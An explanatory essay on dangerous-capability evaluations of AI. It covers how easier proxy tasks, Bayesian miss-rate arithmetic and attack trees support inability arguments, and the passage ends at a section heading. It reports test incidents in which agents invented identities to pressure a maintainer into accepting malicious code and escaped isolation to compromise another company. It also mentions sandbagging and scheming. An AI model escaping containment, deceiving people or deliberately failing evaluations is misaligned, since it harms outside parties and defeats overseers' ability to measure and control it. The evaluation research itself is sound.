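# Designing easier proxy tasks so that an AI model's failure is evidence it lacks a dangerous capability

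## What a proxy task is and why evaluators test an easier one

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something that causes serious harm, or help a person do it. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI systems acting outside human control. AI developers run them before releasing a model, and so do public bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They have no better way to find out what a model can do, because its skills emerge from training and are not built in one by one. Barnett and Thiergart observe in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then.

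The *threat task* is the harmful activity that a model might be able to carry out. Evaluators cannot let a model attempt it. Testing a model by having it break into a hospital's computers would be a crime with victims, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes direct tests involving biological weapons as dangerous in themselves. Evaluators therefore use a *proxy task*, a safer task whose result is evidence about the threat task.

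In a hypothetical example, the threat task is for an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a many-step job on its own, to break into a well-defended company network and take a file. The company repairs known flaws quickly and employs people to watch for intruders. For the proxy task, evaluators build a small practice network with no defences and leave a known flaw in one machine. They tell the agent which machine has the flaw and what the flaw is. The agent passes if it reads a particular file on that machine. The file contains a random string of characters so that evaluators can tell whether the agent reached it.

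Real evaluators run similar tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks that imitate working systems, and even these can go wrong. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a range exercise in July 2026, for which AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. One agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts a worse case at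 OpenAI that same July, in which models under test escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The primer concludes that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

### Inability arguments

Suppose the agent fails to read the file on the practice network. The developer would like to use that failure in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries use safety cases. Clymer and colleagues adapt the practice to AI. In their version, the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a set period of deployment is below some threshold (0.1% in their example).

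A story about a robber and a diamond illustrates the arguments available for a model's safety. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, because the robber does not steal, because the head of a security service vouches for its safety, or because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The last case illustrates the *inability argument*, the claim that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even with no safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this argument the simplest and best understood in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A developer who relies on restrictions, like the jail, has to keep them working, but a developer whose model is far from capable of the harm has much less to fear if someone steals the model or strips out its refusals.

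Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims. In plain words:

1. A red team, meaning specialists who play the attacker, has listed the strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained the system.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has trained it further to pass them, for example on demonstrations by humans.
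4. That further training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing throughout the deployment, although it may learn and people may modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the system itself.

The evaluator observes only the model's failure. The other premises are judgements, and some are easier to defend than others. With the practice network, the red team can easily defend the claim that any agent able to rob the company could also read a file off an open machine whose weak spot it already knew. The red team's own competence is harder to defend, and Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies.

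According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers in 2024 argued that their systems could not cause a catastrophe mainly on the grounds that the systems weren't capable enough. Clymer and colleagues expected this argument to stop working, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. It no longer works for hacking by the most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. Developers still make the argument about other harms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's version for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend.

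### Why failure and success carry different weight

To rob the company, the agent must find a flaw, use it, avoid the people watching, locate the file and get it out. In the practice network, it only has to use a flaw and read a file. An agent that can't do this easier task is unlikely to manage the full one, so failure is evidence that it couldn't rob the company. Success doesn't settle whether it could, because the practice task doesn't test finding flaws or escaping notice.

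Luca Righetti noted the "weird one-directionality" of tests of whether AI could help a layperson make a biological weapon. A model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy repeated his point in a 2025 call for research proposals, as a reason to fund harder tests.

When a model passes an easier task, evaluators still don't know whether it could do the harder one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in April 2026. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not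 say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones, since the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because those omissions made the test easier, a failure would have been more convincing evidence that the model couldn't attack a well-defended network. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. That was better evidence about whether they could attack a well-defended company than the 2026 success is about whether Mythos Preview can.

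AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Although nobody has shown these models robbing a guarded company, an argument that they are incapable of carrying out this threat would no longer be credible.

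Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it cannot. This is compatible with using an easier proxy task to show inability, because the reasoning involves two separate inferences. When evaluators reason from test runs to ability at the proxy task, success is conclusive. An agent that has read the file once can read it, while ten failures may come from bad luck, poor instructions or a missing tool. When they reason from the proxy task to the threat task, inability carries over. Clymer and colleagues conflate these inferences when they write that a developer can easily demonstrate a dangerous capability by having a system pass an array of proxy tasks. If the proxies are easier than the threat, a pass demonstrates only that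 the system can do the proxies.

An inability argument therefore needs the model to fail the proxy because it really cannot do the task, and such failures are hard to obtain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and notes that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. That assessment seems fair for the strongest models, but it is too pessimistic about a model that cannot read a file on an undefended machine even when given every help.

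### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Failing a *rule-out test* is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, while passing a *rule-in test* is strong evidence that it has one. Developers use both terms. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists rule-in and rule-out thresholds among the methods in one developer's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's testing.

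In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about evaluations he had helped to develop at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) gave an extreme example of ruling in. If a model guessed his password just from looking at him, that would be really scary. But practised burglars and professional spies couldn't do it either, and they can still be dangerous. Duvenaud argued that such tasks are very easy to invent, and a developer who reports that a model failed one has shown almost nothing about whether it is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the system performs poorly.

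Whether failure on a test can rule anything out depends on the threat task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the Zero Energy test in any attempt. That is some evidence that it could not rob companies whose networks are better defended than the one in the test. It is almost no evidence about the many companies with weaker defences, because robbing them is easier than passing the test.

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes more work than ruling it out. Open Philanthropy expects it to require harder and more relevant tasks, more comprehensive testing, adversarial attempts to find the upper limit of a model's performance, testing after release and close work with specialists, and says even this may not be enough. A test that could either establish the capability or rule it out would have to be about as hard as the threat task, so evaluators would nearly have to recreate the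 task they were trying to avoid.

### Resemblance, correlation and necessity

Evaluators justify proxy tasks on several grounds, which are easy to confuse. One is that the proxy resembles the threat, but resemblance alone doesn't show which task is harder. For example, evaluators could copy a company's network machine by machine, then give the agent one hour and no internet access. An agent able to rob the real company over a week might still fail this test.

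Scores on a proxy may also *correlate* with success at the threat. For example, models that score higher on a written quiz about network security might also tend to be better at breaking into networks. Contest mathematics would probably show the same pattern, because stronger models tend to be better at most things. Such a correlation helps predict how a typical model will do, but a particular model could still fail the quiz and break into the company, and a safety case has to rule that out.

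A model's failure at a proxy task is informative when the proxy is both easier than the threat task and required by it. Barnett and Thiergart state that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, and that an unanticipated alternative path to the harm would undo the argument. Writing a convincing fraudulent email, for example, is easier than robbing the company, but an intruder can get in without one. Exploiting a security flaw may be required, but evaluators could plant one so obscure that the proxy becomes harder than anything an intruder would face at the company.

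A *precursor* is a skill or step that the threat task requires. In forecasting, the word also means a skill that appears in models earlier than the dangerous ones, which developers watch for so that they can stop when they see it. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often rely on two premises, that such early signs will appear and that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. A skill can appear earlier without being required for the threat task. For example, models may write passable poetry before they can break into networks, but breaking into networks does not require that skill.

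Clymer and colleagues' example proxies vary a good deal by this standard. For an AI system breaking into a laboratory's servers, they suggest identifying weaknesses in login systems from a list of relevant information. This resembles the practice network, since the list removes much of the work. For an AI system that survives on the internet by earning its own money, they suggest setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A system that failed this might earn its money elsewhere, so the failure would be weaker evidence that it couldn't support itself.

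Goemans and colleagues use all three relations within about a page of their template. They define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. They then call the tasks adequate if failure implies that the risk is of no concern, and add that this means the tasks should accurately reflect real-world conditions. The last step does not follow. The practice network differs from the company's network because it has no guards and somebody has pointed out a flaw in it, and failure on it is strong evidence because of those differences.

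Open Philanthropy sets a stricter standard for the tests it wants to fund, which is that high scores should correspond to high real-world performance and low scores to poor performance. A rule-out test only needs low scores to correspond to poor performance. The proxy would still be a good one if an agent passed on the practice network every time but was useless against the company.

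## How far a failure should lower the estimate of danger

An evaluator who sees the agent fail on the practice network should think it less likely that the agent could rob the company. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. The evaluator has to supply three numbers:

- the *prior*, which is the probability, before the test, that the model can do the threat task;
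- the *miss rate*, which is the chance that a model able to do the threat task nevertheless fails the proxy;
- the chance that a model unable to do the threat task fails the proxy.

If "able" means able to do the threat task, Bayes' rule gives these two probabilities for a model that has failed:

P(able | fails) = P(fails | able) × P(able) ÷ P(fails)

P(unable | fails) = P(fails | unable) × P(unable) ÷ P(fails)

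Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(fails). The result is in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after a failure = prior odds × miss rate ÷ chance that an incapable model fails**

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the agent could rob the company, which is odds of 0.25. Capable models fail the proxy task 5% of the time (the miss rate), and incapable models fail it 80% of the time. After a failure, the odds are 0.25 × 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.016, so the probability drops from 20% to about 1.5%. If the agent passes, the evaluator uses the pass rates instead, which are 95% for capable models and 20% for incapable ones. The odds become 0.25 × 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or about 1.19, and the probability rises only to about 54%.

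Counting imaginary models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models, 200 could rob the company and 800 could not. Ten of the 200 fail the proxy and so do 640 of the 800, so only 10 of the 650 failing models are dangerous. Of the 350 that pass, 190 are dangerous.

### What each number does

The prior comes from what the textbook chapter *Bayesian Answers* calls background knowledge about the hypothesis, which here would include earlier models' results and this model's scores on other tests. The prior can account for most of the confidence in a safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn that a claim may look well supported after a test only because it was already likely beforehand, so they compare the probabilities before and after. In the example, the test raises the probability that the agent is incapable from 80% to 98.5%, a contribution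 of 18.5 percentage points.

The failure rate among incapable models mostly affects how far a pass raises the estimate. It is below 100% because some agents can read a file on an open machine without being able to rob a guarded company. If half of the incapable models passed, a failure would still lower the estimate to 2.4%, but a pass would raise it only to 32%.

The miss rate limits how reassuring a failure can be. Incapable models cannot fail more than 100% of the time, so the odds after a failure can't be lower than the prior odds multiplied by the miss rate. To lower the estimate from 20% to 0.1% with one test, an evaluator would need a miss rate of at most 0.4%. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* observes that systems in other industries that could cause severe harm typically have to meet failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and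 that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system's behaviour alone.

### Hoop tests and negative diagnoses

Political scientists use similar reasoning in process tracing, which tests explanations of an event against detailed evidence about how it unfolded. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, building on categories that Stephen Van Evera published in 1997. Failing a *hoop test* eliminates a hypothesis, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a *smoking-gun test* confirms a hypothesis, while failing only weakens it. A *straw-in-the-wind test* shifts opinion slightly in either direction, and a *doubly decisive test* would both confirm one hypothesis and eliminate its rivals.

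Collier illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer called Straker dies from a savage blow to the head. Someone drugged a stable boy with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that night. Simpson, a suspect from outside the household, therefore fails a hoop test. Simpson also looks timid. If a timid man could never strike such a blow, he fails another hoop test, but if a timid man is merely unlikely to do so, Simpson's appearance is only a straw in the wind.

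The practice network is a hoop test for the hypothesis that the agent could rob the company. As with Simpson's appearance, the test's strength depends on how firmly the evaluator believes that a capable agent would pass. Duvenaud's example of a model guessing his password from his face would be a smoking-gun test. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs with turning the yes-or-no categories into continuous scales. On those scales, a good hoop test has a low miss rate, and a false hypothesis almost never passes a good smoking-gun test.

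Doctors have a rule of thumb that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules a disease out. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. If the disease is the ability to rob the company and a positive result is passing the proxy, the practice network has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The miss rate is 100% minus the sensitivity, or 5%.

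The rule of thumb omits specificity, which also matters. If a test is positive for 95% of people, sick or healthy, its sensitivity is 95%, but a negative result is no evidence of health because sick and healthy people are equally likely to get one. A proxy that nearly every model passes could have the same defect. If its only failures are software crashes that affect 5% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones, a failure is no evidence that a model lacks the capability.

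Medical researchers can measure how often a test misses a disease by giving it to patients whose disease they have confirmed in some other way. AI evaluators don't have a large group of models known to be able to rob a well-defended company, and they can't identify such models by letting them try. They mostly have to estimate the miss rate by thinking through how a capable model could fail the proxy task.

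### Three ways a capable model can fail

A capable model may have a *bypass route*, a way to cause the harm without the skill the proxy tests. For example, an agent might be very bad at exploiting software flaws but very good at persuading a company's employees to hand over their passwords. It could rob the company but would fail the proxy, because the practice network has no employees to persuade.

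The proxy may also contain *extraneous difficulty*, meaning anything that makes the proxy hard but is absent from the real threat task. For example, the practice machine might accept commands only through an outdated program that garbles the agent's typing. An agent with the right skill could fail there and still succeed at the company, where the software is modern.

Finally, a model may fail because of poor *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and computing effort used to get its best performance, or because it was unlucky in the few attempts it was given. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes an early case in which GPT-4 Turbo initially solved 5% of the problems on a test of exploiting a common type of memory error. With better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, it solved 71% in one attempt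 and all of them when allowed several. A model may also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose that 10% of capable models lack the tested skill and would use a bypass route instead. Of the rest, 5% fail because of extraneous difficulty, and 5% of those still left fail because of weak elicitation or bad luck. A capable model then passes with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%, so the miss rate is about 19%. A failure lowers the estimate of danger from 20% to 5.5%, which is still useful, but the new estimate is more than three times as high as it would be with a 5% miss rate.

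If evaluators don't know how the causes overlap, they can add the three percentages. The sum, 20%, is the highest the miss rate could be and gives an estimate of 5.9%. Barrett and colleagues apply the same cautious method to whole safety cases.

The split also helps evaluators decide what to do next. Running the practice test 100 more times reduces the part of the miss rate that comes from bad luck, but not the part that comes from agents that would have asked an employee for the password.

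### When a model fails several proxies

Developers usually report many tests, but each failure counts as fully separate evidence only if the results are independent. A second practice network might have a different flaw, on which incapable models also fail 80% of the time. If the two results were fully independent, a capable model would fail both with probability 0.188 × 0.188, or about 3.5% (0.188 is the 19% miss rate before rounding), and an incapable one with probability 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. Failing both would then lower the estimate from 20% to about 1.4%.

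But the results are not independent, because an agent that gets in by persuading employees will fail on both networks. Assume that there is a 10% chance that a capable model bypasses the tested skill in this way, and that the two results are otherwise independent. A capable model then fails both proxies with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0975², or about 10.9%, where 0.0975 is the chance that a model with the tested skill fails one proxy. After both failures, the estimate is 4.1%, about 1.4 percentage points lower than the 5.5% after one failure.

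Put differently, a capable model that has failed the first network has a 58% chance of failing the second, where independence would make it 19%. Barrett and colleagues give a general formula for this. With C for the claim being supported and E1 and E2 for two pieces of evidence, the second multiplies confidence in the claim by

P(E2 | C and E1) ÷ P(E2 | E1)

Here C is the claim that the model is incapable, and E1 and E2 are the two failures. The second failure adds the most evidence for C when a capable model that had failed the first task would be unlikely to fail the second. Barrett and colleagues call such evidence diverse. Failures on two practice networks of the same kind are not very diverse, because an agent that fails on one, whatever the reason, will probably fail on the other.

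Faults in elicitation can be shared too. Suppose the same bad instructions or sandbagging affect both networks, so that capable models that fail on one because of poor elicitation also fail on the other. Failing both then gives an estimate of 5.4%, so the second test barely lowers the estimate. However many networks a model fails on, the estimate cannot fall below about 2.4% as long as 10% of capable models would use the shared bypass, even if incapable models never pass any test.

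Overlapping tests weaken Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to act on that knowledge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that nine of the eleven tested much the same thing, whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, and counted only about three distinct tests overall. A model could fail all nine and still learn about its situation in another way, for example from notes kept between sessions.

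The reviewers also found that a model could fail these tests because it lacked persistence or skill with tools, even if it understood its situation well enough to be dangerous. They judged the failures to be moderate evidence that the model did not reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence for the claim that mattered, that it lacked the awareness it would need in actual use.

### From task results to a probability of danger

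*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes how evaluators could go from a set of task results to a probability that a model has a capability. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows showing which ones depend on or influence which others.
2. Choose tasks that measure the capabilities in the graph.
3. Run each task and turn the result into a probability that the model can do it.
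4. Combine these into an overall probability for the capability of concern.

For the robbery, the graph might contain the five steps from finding a flaw to getting the file out. If all five are required, the probability that the agent can do the whole job can't exceed the probability that it can do the step it finds hardest. If there is only a 3% chance that the agent can use a flaw even when shown one, there is at most a 3% chance that it can rob the company. An evaluator making an inability argument therefore needs only one step that the model clearly cannot do, as long as no route avoids that step.

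Multiplying the probabilities is riskier because it treats the steps as independent. If evaluators give an agent a 30% chance at each of the five steps, they get about a 0.2% chance that it can do all five. But the same general skill probably helps with every step, so an agent that can do one is more likely to manage the others. The true chance could be anywhere up to 30%.

The paper says that most dangerous-capability evaluations can be understood in these terms, although evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign the probabilities. It also lists the procedure's assumptions, which correspond closely to the causes of a miss. The graph must include every capability that could lead to harm, and the tasks must cover the whole graph, or a bypass route may go unnoticed. The tasks must also be realistic enough to predict what the model does in use, and elicitation must bring out performance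 close to the model's ceiling.

Barrett and colleagues later put numbers on a small piece of a cyber inability case expanded from Goemans and colleagues' template. This piece is the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components, so 95% confidence in it requires about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With more ordinary illustrative values, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three main parts, overall confidence came to about 20%, and a full safety case has many more components.

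To put probabilities on individual doubts, Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, then revised them for up to five rounds after seeing one another's answers. They put the chance that evaluators under pressure would bias their choice of tasks at 66%, and the chance that a model would get past further training by scheming at 19%. Across ten repeats of the exercise, the answers typically varied by four to seven percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but this doesn't show that the estimates are right, since copies of one model can all agree on a wrong answer.

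*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate the probability that a criminal group using a hypothetical model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The specialists were told the hardest task that the model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. If the model could solve only the easy problems, their answer is already an estimate of danger after a failure. This avoids the need for a separate prior and miss rate, but readers can't see what the specialists assumed about either. For example, they can't tell whether specialists who gave a low estimate considered bypass routes and dismissed them or never thought of any.

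*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this approach to whole attacks. It links benchmark scores to the chance of success at each stage, and then to expected annual losses. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage assuming the attacker has completed the previous one, which avoids treating the stages as independent.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes relying more on data. Researchers would use trials on older models to learn how benchmark scores relate to harmful *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI than without it. They would then predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passed a set threshold. This could work well for a model that resembles its predecessors, but it would be least reliable for one that had learned to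 cause harm in a new way. Such a model is also the most likely to fail an old proxy while being dangerous.

Some scores that look like risk estimates are not probabilities. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, multiplies how often a model complies with harmful requests by how harmful its answers are. The result is in points on a marking scheme, and the paper states that it is not a calibrated probability of real-world harm.

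### When the inputs are guesses

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the inputs. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their template because they thought a numerical one would suggest more rigour than is yet possible. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* says that numerical probabilities from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases in other fields, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and only one had a positive view.

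The objection is right that nobody should approve a model based on a single estimate, since the formula that gave 1.5% would have given 5.5% with a different guess about bypass routes. But an evaluator who refuses to use numbers still has to decide whether a failure is reassuring enough, and that decision depends on the same guesses.

Evaluators can instead try a range of values for each input and see how much the estimate changes. The table below starts from the example with a 19% miss rate, where the estimate after a failure is 5.5%, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are invented.

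| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 5% to 50% | 1.2% to 19% |
| Incapable models that fail | 80% | 60% to 100% | 7.3% to 4.5% |
| Bypass routes | 10% | 2% to 30% | 3.5% to 10% |
| Extraneous difficulty | 5% | 1% to 20% | 4.6% to 9.0% |
| Weak elicitation or bad luck | 5% | 1% to 60% | 4.6% to 17% |

With these ranges, the exact number of incapable models that fail hardly matters, so evaluators need not spend much effort estimating it. Elicitation matters a great deal, because at the bad end of its range a failure lowers the estimate only from 20% to 17%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* refers to this situation when it says that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. The GPT-4 Turbo case shows that a range this wide is not absurd when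 evaluators have made little effort, but it would be too pessimistic for a team that had trained the model on the task and tried many kinds of scaffolding.

The estimate of danger after a failure depends most on the prior, but people with different priors can still agree on how strong the evidence is. With a 19% miss rate, a failure divides the odds of danger by about 4.3, whatever the prior odds were. A developer can publish that factor and let readers apply it to their own priors. Readers who use it also accept the developer's guesses about bypass routes and elicitation, so the developer should publish those too.

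The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case tried this kind of weighing but decided not to publish point estimates, because they considered the inputs too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. The two reviewers who did the work found that it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but the outputs were not directly useful. For now, the formula seems useful for examining evidence in this way, but not for the estimates it produces. For example, it may show two evaluators that they disagree because one puts the chance of a bypass route at 2% and the other at 30%. More runs on the practice network will not resolve that disagreement, so they need to look for other ways into the company.

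## Finding a skill that every route to the harm needs

Computer security specialists have a standard method for listing the ways to attack a system. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of achieving it underneath, then breaks each of those down further. In its main example, the goal is to open a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner, for example by bribery.

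The tree has OR nodes, where the attacker needs only one of the branches, and AND nodes, where the attacker needs all of them. Opening the safe is an OR node with four branches. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because it requires both listening in and getting the owner to say the combination aloud. The analyst marks each of the lowest steps as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is impossible only if all its branches are impossible, while an AND node is impossible if any of its branches is.

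An inability argument depends on the AND nodes, where one step that the agent can't do is enough. If the step is only one alternative at an OR node, a failure leaves the alternatives open. Evaluators can therefore choose what to test as follows:

1. List the actors who might cause the harm, and what each of them already has.
2. List the routes open to each actor and draw them as a tree.
3. Look for a step that lies on every route.
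4. If there isn't one, choose a set of steps such that every route needs at least one of them, and require the model to fail at all of them.

### What the actor already has

The list starts with actors because the same step can stop one actor but not another. Schneier notes that a company worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail, but one worried about organised crime has to consider expensive attacks by people willing to go to jail. CSIS compares an actor's money, skills, equipment and contacts to the rungs of a ladder. Different actors already have different rungs, and AI is dangerous when it supplies the ones they lack.

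In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) consider a case where the attackers are software developers who work in critical infrastructure. The developers can already program and know the target, so a model that can't help with either could still make them more dangerous. Gekker and colleagues choose to test whether the model can move between machines inside the network, which the developers may not know how to do.

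Goemans and colleagues define a risk model as a combination of an actor, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, since a system that can't enable those probably can't enable the harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but people usually judge difficulty by what is hard for humans, and an AI system may have different strengths. They also warn that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a list of risk models drawn from public sources will have gaps. They suggest asking national cybersecurity authorities for help.

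In the running example, the actor is the agent itself. It has software tools and an internet connection but no human accomplice.

### The routes into the company

To take the file, the agent has to get into the network, move from the first machine it reaches to the one that holds the file, and send the file out. It also has to follow a long plan, remembering what it has tried and recovering from mistakes over hundreds of actions. These requirements form an AND node. Getting in is an OR node with three branches: exploiting a software flaw, using stolen passwords, and deceiving staff into giving it access.

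The practice task tests only whether the agent can exploit a flaw. If it fails, two other ways in are still open, and human intruders often use them. According to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from its security firm Mandiant, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, but they accounted for only 32% of cases. Deceiving people accounted for 11% by telephone and 6% by email. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) put phishing, or deception by message or call, first in early 2026, at over a third of the cases in which its investigators could tell how the intruder got in. The sources disagree about which route is most common, but even a rare route is enough to show that exploiting flaws isn't necessary.

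Some intruders use access that someone else has already gained. SecurityWeek reports that 10% of Mandiant's cases began with such a prior compromise. The median time between the first break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An agent that could buy access this way would need no skill at breaking in.

All these routes lead to a machine inside the network, and the agent still has to get from there to the file. Moving through the network and keeping the plan on track are therefore better skills to test than exploiting the first flaw.

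The evaluators therefore change the practice task so that the agent starts on one machine, with an ordinary employee's account, and the file is on a second machine. They tell the agent where to find the known flaw in the second machine and a working password for it. The agent passes if it reads the file by either method, because intruders can move between machines with stolen passwords as well as with flaws. If the task accepted only the flaw, an agent could fail it and still be able to move between machines with a stolen password, the same bypass the evaluators had removed from the entry step.

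If this cut the share of capable models with a bypass route from 10% to 2%, the earlier estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous despite failing the proxy task would fall from 5.5% to 3.5%.

### When no single step is enough

Schneier advises giving the finished tree to someone else to add whatever they think of, and repeating this, possibly over several months. Suppose a colleague looks at the evaluators' tree and points out that the agent could simply persuade an employee to email it the file. It might need only one good message, with no movement through the network and not much of a plan. The routes now look like this:

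| Route | Exploit a flaw to get in | Deceive a person | Move through the network | Keep a long plan on course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen passwords | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deceiving staff to get access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuading an employee to send the file | No | Yes | No | No |

No column has a "yes" in every row. But every route requires either moving through the network or deceiving a person, so an agent that can do neither can't rob the company by any of these routes.

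Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, give an exact version of this idea. They call a set of attack steps *critical* if the intruder can't reach the goal without using at least one of them. If C is the set, and each route is written as the set of steps it uses, then C is critical when

**C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every route R that reaches the goal**

In words, C and each route have at least one step in common. Mathematicians call such a C a hitting set. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so exact methods can become impractically slow on large problems. Jha and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut, which picks the step that lies on the most routes, crosses those routes off, and repeats until none are left. In the table, this first picks either movement or planning, which each lie on three routes, and then deception.

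Jha and colleagues wanted small sets because a defender has to block every step in the set. An evaluator instead wants a set of steps the model cannot do. Current models write persuasive messages well, so the agent will probably pass a test of deception and the argument will fail. A larger set of skills the agent lacks would be more useful than a set of two that includes one it has. In this example no such set exists, because persuading an employee to send the file requires only deception.

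Requiring an agent to fail every proxy also limits the miss rate. An agent that can rob the company by a listed route must have at least one of the skills in the set, so it fails every proxy only if the proxy for that skill misses it. If there are two proxies and each misses 5% of the agents that can rob the company this way and have its skill, together they miss at most 10% of all agents that can. However, each extra skill gives a harmless agent another chance to pass a proxy, and after a single pass the evaluator can no longer rule out every listed route.

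The developer could instead narrow the threat task to companies where no employee can send the file out. Every remaining route would then require moving through the network. But the safety case would no longer cover companies where an employee can email the file, so the developer would need a different argument for those.

Software can find combinations of steps that people overlook. Jha and colleagues generated their graphs automatically, working backwards from the intruder's goal. In a small example with two target machines and four types of attack step, three of the four types were indispensable. When they added two more machines, four more types of step and some further details, the graph grew to 5,948 points and 68,364 connections, too many to draw by hand. They proved that their graphs contain every possible attack, but only within the model of the network that somebody has written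 down. The small example did not include deceiving an employee as a type of step, so the software could not have found that route.

### Costly steps are not always necessary

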